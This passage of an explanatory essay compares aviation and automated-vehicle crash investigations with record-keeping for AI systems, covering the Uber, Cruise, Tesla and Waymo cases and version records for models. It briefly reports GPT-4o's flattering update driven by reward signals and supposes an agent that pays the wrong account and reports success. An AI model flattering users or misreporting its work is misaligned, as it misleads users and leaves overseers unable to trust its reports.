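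US law also forbids the NTSB to release the audio to the public, so it publishes written transcripts instead. The ban stems from the 1988 crash of a Delta flight, according to NPR's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private*. Shortly before take-off, the crew had joked about the flight attendants' dating habits, "in case we crash". They had failed to set the wing flaps properly, and the aircraft crashed moments later. The release of the recording embarrassed the pilots and the airline, and Congress then passed the ban.

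ICAO wants investigation records protected because people who fear the consequences tell investigators less, which is also why investigations are kept apart from lawsuits. The protection isn't absolute. When a court wants a record, the country's designated authority weighs the court's need for it against the harm that disclosure would do to future investigations. Many countries lack such safeguards. According to slides on SKYbrary (2020), worldwide implementation of laws against disclosing cockpit recordings was about 49 per cent.

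The case for protection is plausible, but it rests mainly on expectations about how people will behave, so it applies only partly to AI. Secrecy won't make a language model's log more revealing, but it could affect whether an engineer who switched off a payment check tells an investigator why. The text in an agent's log also belongs largely to customers and to strangers whose emails the agent has read. Unlike pilots, they are not trained professionals who accepted a recorder as part of the job, so they may need stronger protection.

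Publishing a processed version of a record can be risky too. In November 2025 a UPS cargo plane crashed in Louisville, Kentucky, killing 15 people. Investigators heard an unexplained ringing on the cockpit recording, and the NTSB published spectrograms, which are images of the frequencies in a sound. In May 2026 members of the public turned the images back into audio. One of them, who knew nothing about audio, told NPR that it took him about ten minutes with AI coding tools. The NTSB temporarily closed its dockets for all investigations, and at the end of May it was still reviewing 41 of them. Companies that publish redacted AI logs could make the same mistake, because it's hard to predict what someone with better tools will recover.

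### The ethical black box

The recorder on the Bristol exoskeleton grew out of a 2017 proposal by the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka for an ethical black box. In *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield (2019) restates the idea that the law should require all robots, and some AIs, to carry a standard device that continuously records inputs, key decisions and internal state, with the time of each entry.

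The 2020 paper by Winfield and colleagues describes a recorder for Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors. It would store samples from the cameras and microphones, the commands to the motors, the actual positions of the joints, everything the robot says or displays, and the state of its battery and internet connection. Ideally it would keep both the sound of a spoken command and the text that the speech recogniser produced, so that an investigator could tell whether the robot had misheard.

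A recorder is only useful if somebody investigates. Winfield writes that "accident investigation is a human process of discovery and reconstruction", and the 2020 paper illustrates this with a fictional accident. Rose, an elderly woman who lives with a care robot, falls off a chair in her kitchen. The robot should call for help but doesn't, and a neighbour finds her on the floor.

The robot's log shows that its connection to the central hub of Rose's smart home had been failing on and off for 24 hours. Data from its cameras and other sensors was faulty, and the log had no entry for the fall. Interviews revealed that a cleaner had been following the retirement complex's instructions to wipe the robot with disinfectant every week, which had almost certainly damaged the sensors. They also revealed that Rose had forgotten to wear her alarm bracelet.

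The investigators then draw a graph that runs backwards from the accident to its causes, a method known as why-because analysis. For each link they ask whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. The graph also includes things that should have happened but didn't. It shows that the robot did not cause the fall, and that the bracelet would not have helped because its signal went through the same faulty hub. The recommendations include a backup mobile connection and a change to the cleaning routine. The robot had asked Rose aloud for help with its connection, and the investigators also recommend that it alert an engineer instead.

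Because Winfield and colleagues invented both the accident and the evidence, the example illustrates their method but doesn't test it. Real air accidents can also have causes that no recorder would show. Between 2011 and 2013, several Embraer jets veered off the runway after landing. The NTSB discovered that pilots were clipping heavy chart binders above the steering lever. When a binder fell, it hit the lever and turned the aircraft. A data recorder could show that the aircraft turned, but somebody had to look in the cockpit to find the binders.

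Robots have no equivalent of the NTSB. Winfield and colleagues point out that the family of someone like Rose would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill, and the manufacturer might not have the means to investigate. People have proposed an AI investigation board to address the same problem.

### How far does the comparison with aviation hold?

A regulator certifies an aircraft type before it carries passengers, and the design may then stay in service for decades. But an AI service can get a new model, system prompt or tool in any week, so an accident report that takes 12 months to complete may describe a product that no longer exists.

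But air accident investigators don't study only the certified design. The Otter was designed in the 1950s, but the important fact in 2022 was that one aircraft was missing a ring. Investigators therefore need to know the state of the particular machine on the day, which for an AI system means a record of every component then in use. They also don't always wait for the final report, since the NTSB may issue urgent recommendations before an investigation ends. Recommendations about a particular model will be of little use once it is withdrawn, though those about who may approve a payment can stay useful through many later models. Aviation's methods therefore suit AI better than its timetable does. If an AI developer took 18 years to act on a recommendation, as the FAA did with its rudder rule, the product would be long out of use.

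A model runs as thousands of copies, each of which may be working for a different customer on a different task. An investigator's work is easier in one respect, because the copies have identical weights and a flaw in the weights of one is in all of them. By contrast, an investigator who finds a ring missing from one Otter aircraft can't infer that it is missing from the next. Whether a flaw in the weights does any harm may still depend on the context, which differs from copy to copy.

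The number of incidents is a bigger difficulty, because no board with 400 employees could examine every bad payment by every agent. In aviation, according to Winfield and colleagues, airlines do much of the routine work themselves. Each may carry out hundreds or thousands of small investigations a year, many of them into near misses. These take days or weeks, and national boards concentrate on the major accidents. The safety team is commonly separate from the people who run daily operations, and managers commonly don't use its findings for discipline. AI developers could copy this division of labour without waiting for a public board.

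Outsiders can usually see the wreckage of an aircraft, but the log of an AI agent is stored on the servers of its developer, which may be at fault and could delete or alter the log.

This difference is smaller than it looks, because much of the evidence about an air accident is also in company files. Maintenance records and design documents belong to the airline and the manufacturer, and boards can get them because companies must preserve evidence and boards can subpoena it. A court could enforce a subpoena for a server log just as well. Testing is harder to arrange, since an investigator can take an engine to a laboratory but probably can't run a large commercial model outside the developer's data centres. One solution, based on the NTSB's authority over testing, is for the developer's staff to run the tests while the investigator decides what they do and watches. All of this requires a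 law, because without such powers an investigator using the party system could only ask the developer for help.

Investigators can use those powers only if they know that something happened. People notice when an airliner crashes, but an AI agent can pay the wrong account and report success. Near misses in aviation can also go unnoticed, which is how the San Francisco recording was lost.

A developer that has kept the model and everything the model received can rerun the task that led to the accident as many times as an investigator wants. This gives AI investigators one advantage over aviation investigators, who cannot have a crashed aircraft flown again.

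## What did crashes of automated vehicles reveal about the records?

The NTSB investigates road crashes as well as air accidents, so it has already had to explain the behaviour of cars driven by software. These cars record far more than ordinary cars, but what investigators could learn depended on what the car had recorded and whether the company handed over the data.

### Tempe: the last six seconds

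On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's own driving software, with an employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. It hardly braked before hitting her. The video from its forward-facing camera seems to explain why, since the woman emerges from the dark only about two seconds before the impact.

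The car's own data rules out that reason. Its radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Investigators who visited the road at the same hour also could see much better there than the video suggests.

Uber gave the NTSB the data for the whole trip and, at the investigators' request, a playback of what the sensors had picked up. From this they built a timeline, abridged here. (Lidar, which supplied every label after the first, measures distance with laser light.)

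| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
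| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would probably continue along the lane. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the woman as a new object, so it had no sign that she was moving sideways. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the design made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. So for about four seconds, while she walked steadily towards the car's path, the software predicted that she would stay where she was or travel alongside.

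The software did not place the pedestrian in front of the car until 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding her then required harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use, and in such an emergency the system was designed to delay braking for one second. A car at 43 mph covers about 19 metres in that time. Uber had added the delay because it worried about false alarms. The delay gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over, though no alarm alerted the operator.

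By the end of that second, a crash was unavoidable. The system was designed not to brake hard in that situation, even to soften the impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Nobody could have worked this out from the car's movements. The same movements could have come from a car that never detected the woman, one that recognised her but had faulty brakes, or one that detected her but misjudged where she was going. Each of these faults needs a different repair. The operator couldn't have known either, because the tablet beside her displayed only the route and the car's progress. Volvo's control modules kept between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact. The NTSB used this data to check Uber's figures, but it included nothing about how Uber's software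 had interpreted the scene.

An AI agent can lose information in a similar way when its scaffold shortens the history of a task.

### From the log to the company

Uber's design left emergencies to the operator, so the NTSB looked into what she had been doing and who supervised her. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash. The tablet recorded no input from her in the last 19 minutes. Video from inside the car showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for five of the last six seconds, and for about a third of the time the car had been moving on public roads. Records that police obtained from streaming companies showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip.

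Uber had already been collecting this kind of cabin video, and between April 2017 and February 2018 it used the videos to catch 18 operators breaking its phone policy. But it checked them infrequently, usually after someone reported a colleague, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever checked this operator's videos. In the autumn of 2017, Uber cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. It trained operators to watch for jaywalkers, although its software was not designed to expect them.

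The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there as contributing causes. Investigators with only the cabin video might well have stopped at the operator's distraction. The software log showed how much the design depended on the operator's attention, so Uber's failure to check on it also contributed to the crash. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, removed the braking delay, and went back to two people per car.

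### San Francisco: a crash in two parts

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her too, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then drove about 20 feet with her underneath.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to explain the car's behaviour and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what the company had told regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its regulators. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact either, because the woman landed in the taxi's lane only 0.78 seconds before it reached her. But an attentive human would then have stopped to find out what had happened. Exponent traced the taxi's decision to drive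 on through its data:

1. The woman was lying on the road, and the lidar sensors that the collision detector relied on could pick up only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane.
2. The software therefore placed her beside the car and registered a side impact.
3. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The side impact triggered a manoeuvre to pull over in the outermost lane.
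4. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane mislabelled, so the software went on looking for a place to stop.

The taxi stopped because one of its wheels was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault, and not because it had detected a person. The company had programmed it to travel as much as 100 feet, according to Luu, a programmer who published notes on the law firm's report. One of the taxi's cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time.

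At 9:32 p.m., three minutes after the crash, the taxi sent Cruise's staff a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. The full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system did not send a notification until it had processed all the other data, more than four hours later. By then an engineer had worked out from other records that the taxi had moved again. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed its regulators that day.

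Cruise planned to play the full video in these briefings and let it "speak for itself". In the meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, the internet connection was poor. The presenter paused the video at the moment of impact and never resumed it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. City officials who saw the whole video that afternoon noticed the dragging at once and asked about it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said that Cruise had not shown it the dragging. Cruise had kept no record of that briefing, and Quinn Emanuel could not determine for certain which video the department had seen.

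NHTSA received the full video within hours, but Cruise's first two written reports left out the dragging. A paralegal who had not heard about it drafted the first report, and a week later he stated in an update that there was nothing new. Cruise included the dragging only in its third report, a month after the crash, at GM's urging.

The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit that October. The utilities commission fined the company $112,500 in a settlement, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. The U.S. Attorney's Office release *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* reports that Cruise also agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede or influence its investigation. The deferred prosecution agreement runs for three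 years (Claims Journal, 2024).

Quinn Emanuel had reached the milder conclusion that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. It had reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former Cruise staff, but no regulators. Its clients were Cruise and GM, and Smith (2024), a law scholar, points out that Quinn Emanuel's preliminary report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's. An investigation paid for by a company can be thorough and still leave out what the client would prefer omitted. The facts about the taxi's movements seem more secure because the video, wheel speeds and photographs of the street are consistent, though Exponent also relied on data from Cruise.

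Fortune (2024) reports that Quinn Emanuel's inquiry reconstructed nearly every detail of the accident but could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance team saw. Members of the team, based in Arizona, receive the first report of a crash and can see some of what the car's cameras capture. One of them later recalled being able to "see and hear the bumps". Cruise did not interview the team until more than a week after the crash. By the time Quinn Emanuel learned of two of its members, Cruise had laid off much of its staff. One of the two declined an interview and the other did not reply.

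### Key Largo: the data Tesla said it did not have

In April 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, bent down to pick up his phone while his Tesla Model S was on Autopilot, a driver assistance system. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

Her family and Angulo sued Tesla and asked for the data from the crash. Tesla said it didn't have the data, Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*. But the car had uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla's server within about three minutes, according to Electrek (2025), a news site critical of Tesla that obtained the trial transcripts. Marking the car's own copy for deletion after the upload was standard practice at the time, according to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost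 key evidence in wrongful death suit*.

In 2024, the plaintiffs' lawyers recovered the car's control units from the Florida Highway Patrol. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see its contents. An outside expert, a hacker known as greentheonly, strongly opposed this. A file marked for deletion usually stays in memory until something overwrites it, which may happen when a computer starts up and connects to the internet. He worked instead from a forensic copy, an exact duplicate of the memory. Within minutes he found the data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot, according to the Washington Post story quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling*.

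Tesla has since admitted that it still has a copy. It said it had made an honest mistake, and its lawyer called its handling of the data "clumsy". The plaintiffs could disprove Tesla's statement only because the car had kept its own record of the upload. The police had the hardware for five years, but it was of little use until someone who could read it had a reason to look. Most AI agents have no such hardware, so if the developer says a log is gone, there may be no second copy to check.

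In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, of which $200 million was punitive. The two experts who discussed the data with Insurance Journal in *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) pointed to Tesla's failure to stop drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and to its weak monitoring of drivers. They did not suggest that the award was a penalty for the missing data.

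In February 2026, the judge refused to set aside the verdict, according to the Chinese technology news report *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (IT之家, 2026). In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked a federal appeals court to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive damages, according to another Chinese report, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (快科技, 2026).

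The public knows how Tesla handled this data because the case went to trial, which most cases do not. IT之家 reports that Tesla has settled several others since the verdict, including one over the death of a driver whose Model S drove into a fire engine while on Autopilot in California in 2023. The terms of that settlement are confidential.

Good records can also clear a manufacturer. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that after a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

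### Austin: a wrong answer from a remote assistant

On 12 January 2026 a driverless Waymo taxi drove past a school bus in Austin, Texas, while children were boarding. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so Texas law required traffic to wait. Nobody was hurt. It would have looked to anyone watching as if the software had failed to recognise the school bus.

The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an automated taxi that was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The taxi then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove on.

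This changes what needs fixing. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update because of similar incidents. Better recognition of buses may prevent some of these, but in this one the taxi had already stopped, and a human's mistake set it moving again. The software may also be partly at fault, because it accepted a one-word answer while the stop arms were still out. An investigator would want to know whether it had any way to question that answer. The preliminary report gives the question and the reply, but not what the assistant could see, how sharp the picture was, or how much time the assistant had. These details would help to distinguish a careless answer from a reasonable one based on a bad image.

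Remote staff also matter after a crash. When a Waymo taxi hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. A complete record of either event has to include what the car and the remote worker sent each other. The same problem arises when an AI agent asks a human to approve an action, because a log entry that reads "approved" is of little use without a record of what was on the approver's screen.

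The Austin inquiry began with a pattern of near misses. According to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, the school district had reported at least 19 cases of Waymo cars breaking the law around its buses before the recall, and more followed. The district's buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arms, so it had evidence that didn't come from Waymo. The NTSB has since added an incident from 25 March to the inquiry, the radio station Talk1370 reports. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

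### What the rules make companies record and report

Most new cars have an event data recorder, a small memory that saves a few seconds of data when the car detects a crash. US rules (Part 563 of the federal vehicle safety regulations) don't require one, but they specify what it must store. The list includes speed, accelerator, brakes and seat belts, for the five seconds before the crash. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule extending this period to 20 seconds. The list has no entry for whether a human or software was driving.

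A data storage system for automated driving is meant to fill that gap. UN Regulation No. 157, a 2020 rule for cars that keep their lane automatically, requires an entry whenever the driving system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or starts an emergency manoeuvre. Each entry has a time and a reason, and the software version must be identifiable. China's national standard GB 44497-2024 made these recorders compulsory for new models of automated car from January 2026.

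If the Tempe car had carried only a US event recorder and a UN-type storage system, investigators would have known its speed, that software was driving, and that the operator took the wheel at the last moment. They would not have known that the software had labelled the woman a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Neither device's data list includes what the car detects, where it predicts things will go, or messages to and from remote staff. An event recorder also needs a crash to trigger it, and there was no crash in Austin.

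US regulators have relied heavily on companies to describe their own crashes. At the time of the Cruise crash, an NHTSA order gave companies one day to report a crash that caused injury or damage if automated driving had been in use within 30 seconds of it. Companies then had to update the report after 10 and 30 days. A 2025 amendment extended the deadline for the first report to five days. The order called for a written account of events before, during and after the crash, but some Cruise employees believed they had to describe only the collision itself, which would leave out the dragging.

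California had a separate form with space for a description, but Cruise understood that form to apply only to cars with a testing permit. Its taxi had a deployment permit, the kind for cars in regular service, so the company filed only a form about insurance. If Cruise read the rule correctly, companies had to explain less about crashes of cars in regular service than about crashes of cars being tested.

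Rules that require reports only after a crash also miss most warnings. When NHTSA opened its investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, it listed four incidents, and two of them had appeared only on social media.

### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Manufacturers can reasonably object to the cost of recording all raw sensor data, since a commercial fleet could hardly keep everything from every camera on every trip. But the labels, predicted paths and speeds that make up the Tempe timeline take up very little space. A rule could require those for the whole trip and raw video only for short periods around unusual events. Some video is necessary because Cruise's software never tracked the woman under the car, and only the camera images show her legs. Cost can't explain what happened after the Key Largo crash, because the car had already recorded the data and sent it to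 Tesla automatically.

Privacy is a stronger objection to some records than to others. Uber's cabin video, which was essential to the NTSB, showed an employee at work. The owner of a private car has better reason to refuse a camera that films the driver on every journey. Street footage also affects the privacy of bystanders. The contractor who photographed the scene for Cruise had to bring in his phone instead of uploading the pictures to the usual channel, which he believed was to protect the injured woman. In such cases a company can keep the pictures but limit who sees them.

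Trade secrets justify withholding some details from competitors, though not from investigators. The NTSB published Uber's braking limits, its rules for predicting paths and the exact version number of the software. In the public copy of Exponent's report, Cruise blacked out the software version, the titles of several tables and many pages of analysis. The main causes are still readable, so another maker of driverless cars can learn that a collision detector may mistake the front of a car for its side, but the redactions make it harder for that company to check its own detector for the same flaw.

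## Which version of the system was running?

In the Tempe case, the NTSB could identify the exact version of Uber's driving software. An AI model's name is a much less precise identifier. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year, all under the same name.

A system can behave differently even when its model is unchanged, because the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are only one part of the system. When some users complained in April 2024 that Claude 3 had got worse, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the model file never changes and that tens of thousands of identical servers load it and run the same software (comment reproduced in Willison, 2024). In September 2025 Anthropic had to explain why the quality of one model's answers had depended on which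 servers handled the requests.

### What can change behind one name

The parts in this table can change independently. The customer here is a company that builds an agent on a model another company runs, like the one in the fictional payment case.

| Component | Who controls it | Can the customer see it change? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model developer | Only if the developer announces it |
| System prompt | Customer for its own agent, developer for the developer's own apps | Its own, yes; the developer's, rarely |
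| Sampling settings, such as temperature | Customer, within the provider's limits and defaults | Its own, yes; the defaults, often not |
| Safety filters | Developer, plus any the customer adds | Its own, yes; the developer's, rarely |
| Scaffold code | Whoever built the agent | Yes if it wrote the code; otherwise perhaps a version number |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever supplies the tool | Yes, if the scaffold saves them |
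| Retrieved documents | Their authors, who may be strangers | Only if the scaffold saves copies |
| Stored memory | The agent and its users | Yes, if the customer saves copies |
| Routing between models | Developer or reseller | Rarely |
| Numerical precision | Company that runs the servers | Some companies state it |
| Compiler and hardware | Company that runs the servers | Rarely |

A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers controls most of these parts. Everyone else depends on what providers disclose. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve a model) for two open-weight models. For ten of them, providers did not state the numerical precision. Providers also choose default temperatures, penalties for repeated words and default system prompts, usually without documenting them.

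Few developers publish the system prompts of their own apps. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic and xAI did, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published nothing about the system prompts of their frontier systems. Anthropic's published prompts leave out the tool descriptions, but they are still useful for comparing prompts from different dates, because the archive goes back to July 2024. Willison (2026) used an AI coding tool to split the archive into dated files, so anyone can see which lines changed from one model to the next.

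### How a version record works

A company can build a version record from cryptographic hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from a file's contents. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma changes it completely. With a sound method such as SHA-256, nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash.

The company hashes each component and records the hashes in a dated list, starting a new one whenever a component changes. It also hashes each list to give it an identifier. The scaffold writes the current list's identifier into every log entry, so an investigator can start from a single payment and find out which files were in use.

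For the purchasing agent, the records for two dates might look like this, with each hash cut from 64 characters to four:

| Component | 3 June: invoice paid correctly | 17 June: 48,000 euros sent to the wrong account |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| System prompt | a90f | a90f |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 0.2 |
| Payment filter | d35b | d35b |
| Scaffold | Version 3.8, 51bd | Version 3.9, e204 |
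| Tool descriptions | 08c7 | 08c7 |
| Stored memory | 6ff1 | b29a |
| Serving software, precision, compiler | 44ae | 44ae |
| **Whole list** | **1d83** | **92c6** |

The log entry for the bad payment would contain "92c6" as well as a hash of the supplier's email, the route the request took, and the type of hardware that handled it. The hash, route and hardware type belong in the entry because they can differ from one step to the next.

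Only the scaffold and the stored memory changed between the two dates, so the investigator doesn't need to look into whether the developer quietly updated the model. Suppose the investigator reads in the release notes for version 3.9 that the scaffold now cuts emails after 1,500 words instead of 3,000. The investigator would then check whether the line with the account number is missing from the saved context. If the line is there, the investigator would next read whatever the agent added to its memory after 3 June.

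The comparison shows what changed between the two dates, but the fault may lie in something that stayed the same. For example, the system prompt was the same on both dates. If it never had a rule about changed bank details, that gap would do no harm until a supplier announced new ones.

Investigators also can't recover a file from its hash, so the company has to keep the files too. If the weights are on somebody else's servers, the company can't hash them, so the developer would have to supply the hash and the company would have to take it on trust.

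### GPT-4o: several versions in one week

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, shows how quickly versions can change. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Someone who used GPT-4o every day over those days could have used the old model, the new one, and the new one with a different system prompt. If a conversation on that Monday had led to harm, knowing its exact time might not have been enough to identify the version involved.

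A record of these versions would have identified the new weights, but not why they behaved badly. In this kind of training, reward signals score the model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give answers that score highly. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. To test this explanation, an investigator would want versions of the model trained with each change alone, so the record should include the training data and reward signals.

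OpenAI's tests before release and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but none of the tests for release measured flattery. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it has since admitted that its release notes said too little about the changes.

### Grok: instructions missing from the published prompt

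In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that they could find it because xAI let users read the prompt, and that the company removed the line after they pointed it out.

On 14 May someone at xAI again changed the prompt without authorisation, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The change bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to introduce stricter checks, have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock, and publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

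The published prompts were not enough to explain the next failure, in July, when Grok posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code upstream of the chatbot had added a set of old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. xAI ran experiments to find which lines had caused the behaviour and named three, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison couldn't find that line in the history of the published prompts, which xAI was updating by hand.

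The official prompt file might well have had the same hash before and after the July update, since the extra lines came from other code. A version record therefore needs a hash of the complete text the model received, as well as a hash of the prompt file.

### Claude in 2025: one model, different servers

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems overlapped. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) gives the company's account of the faults.

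The first fault began on 5 August, when about 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version with a much longer context. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests over its servers sent more of them to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent were misrouted. The routing was "sticky", so once one of a user's requests had gone to a wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Fewer than 0.0004 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4 through Google's cloud service were affected.

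The second fault was a wrong setting on TPU servers, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The bug sometimes made the software drop the most likely next token from consideration. It depended on factors such as which operations ran just before and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could fail once and work the next time. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause.

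Anthropic revised its public account as it learned more. On 9 September, its *Model output quality* (2025) reported two faults and described both as resolved. Three days later the company added another affected model, Opus 3, and its post-mortem of 17 September described three faults.

McAllister gives several reasons for the delay. Anthropic's usual tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy controls kept engineers from reading the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs, unless users had submitted them as feedback. The company also had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes to its systems. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to that day's routing change.

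A dated list of changes would have made that link easier to find. But a list with one entry per day for the model would have missed the main feature of this case, that two customers could use the same model in the same minute and only one would get a bad answer. Logging the route and hardware for every request would help with this without exposing any user's text.

### Claude Code in 2026: the same model in a different scaffold

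In April 2026 Anthropic published a post-mortem of another period of complaints, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This time the models and the servers behind them were unaffected, and customers who called the models directly noticed nothing. Anthropic had made three changes to the products around them:

- On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium, to shorten long waits. It reversed this on 7 April.
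- On 26 March it changed the software to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude went on working without the reasons for its earlier actions. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words. A broader set of tests later showed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

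The second change shows why a version number isn't enough. Two users with the same version could get different results if only one of them had left a session idle for long enough. Anthropic's engineers had trouble reproducing the bug because of two unrelated experiments. One ran on a server that only staff used, and the other changed how the product displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact version the public gets.

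### Can outsiders tell that a model has changed?

Customers can't inspect a hosted model's weights, but they can test whether the model has changed by sending it the same question at different times and comparing the answers. The comparison has to be statistical because answers vary even when the model stays the same.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply, together with the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. They repeat this in two periods and average the values for each token. The difference between the periods is

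S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where n is the number of different tokens, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the averages for token i in the first and second period. To see whether S is larger than chance would produce, they pool the samples, split them at random into two groups many times, and count how often a random split gives a difference at least as large.

Chauvin and colleagues tested this on 290 altered versions of five small models. A changed model picked at random would score higher than a randomly picked unchanged one about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 67 per cent for an earlier method that compares whole answers. Hourly checks for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1 prices, against 146 dollars for the earlier method. They then monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months. They found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints at the provider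 Fireworks, and 11 across 71 at Chutes. But only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large reseller, return the probabilities the method needs.

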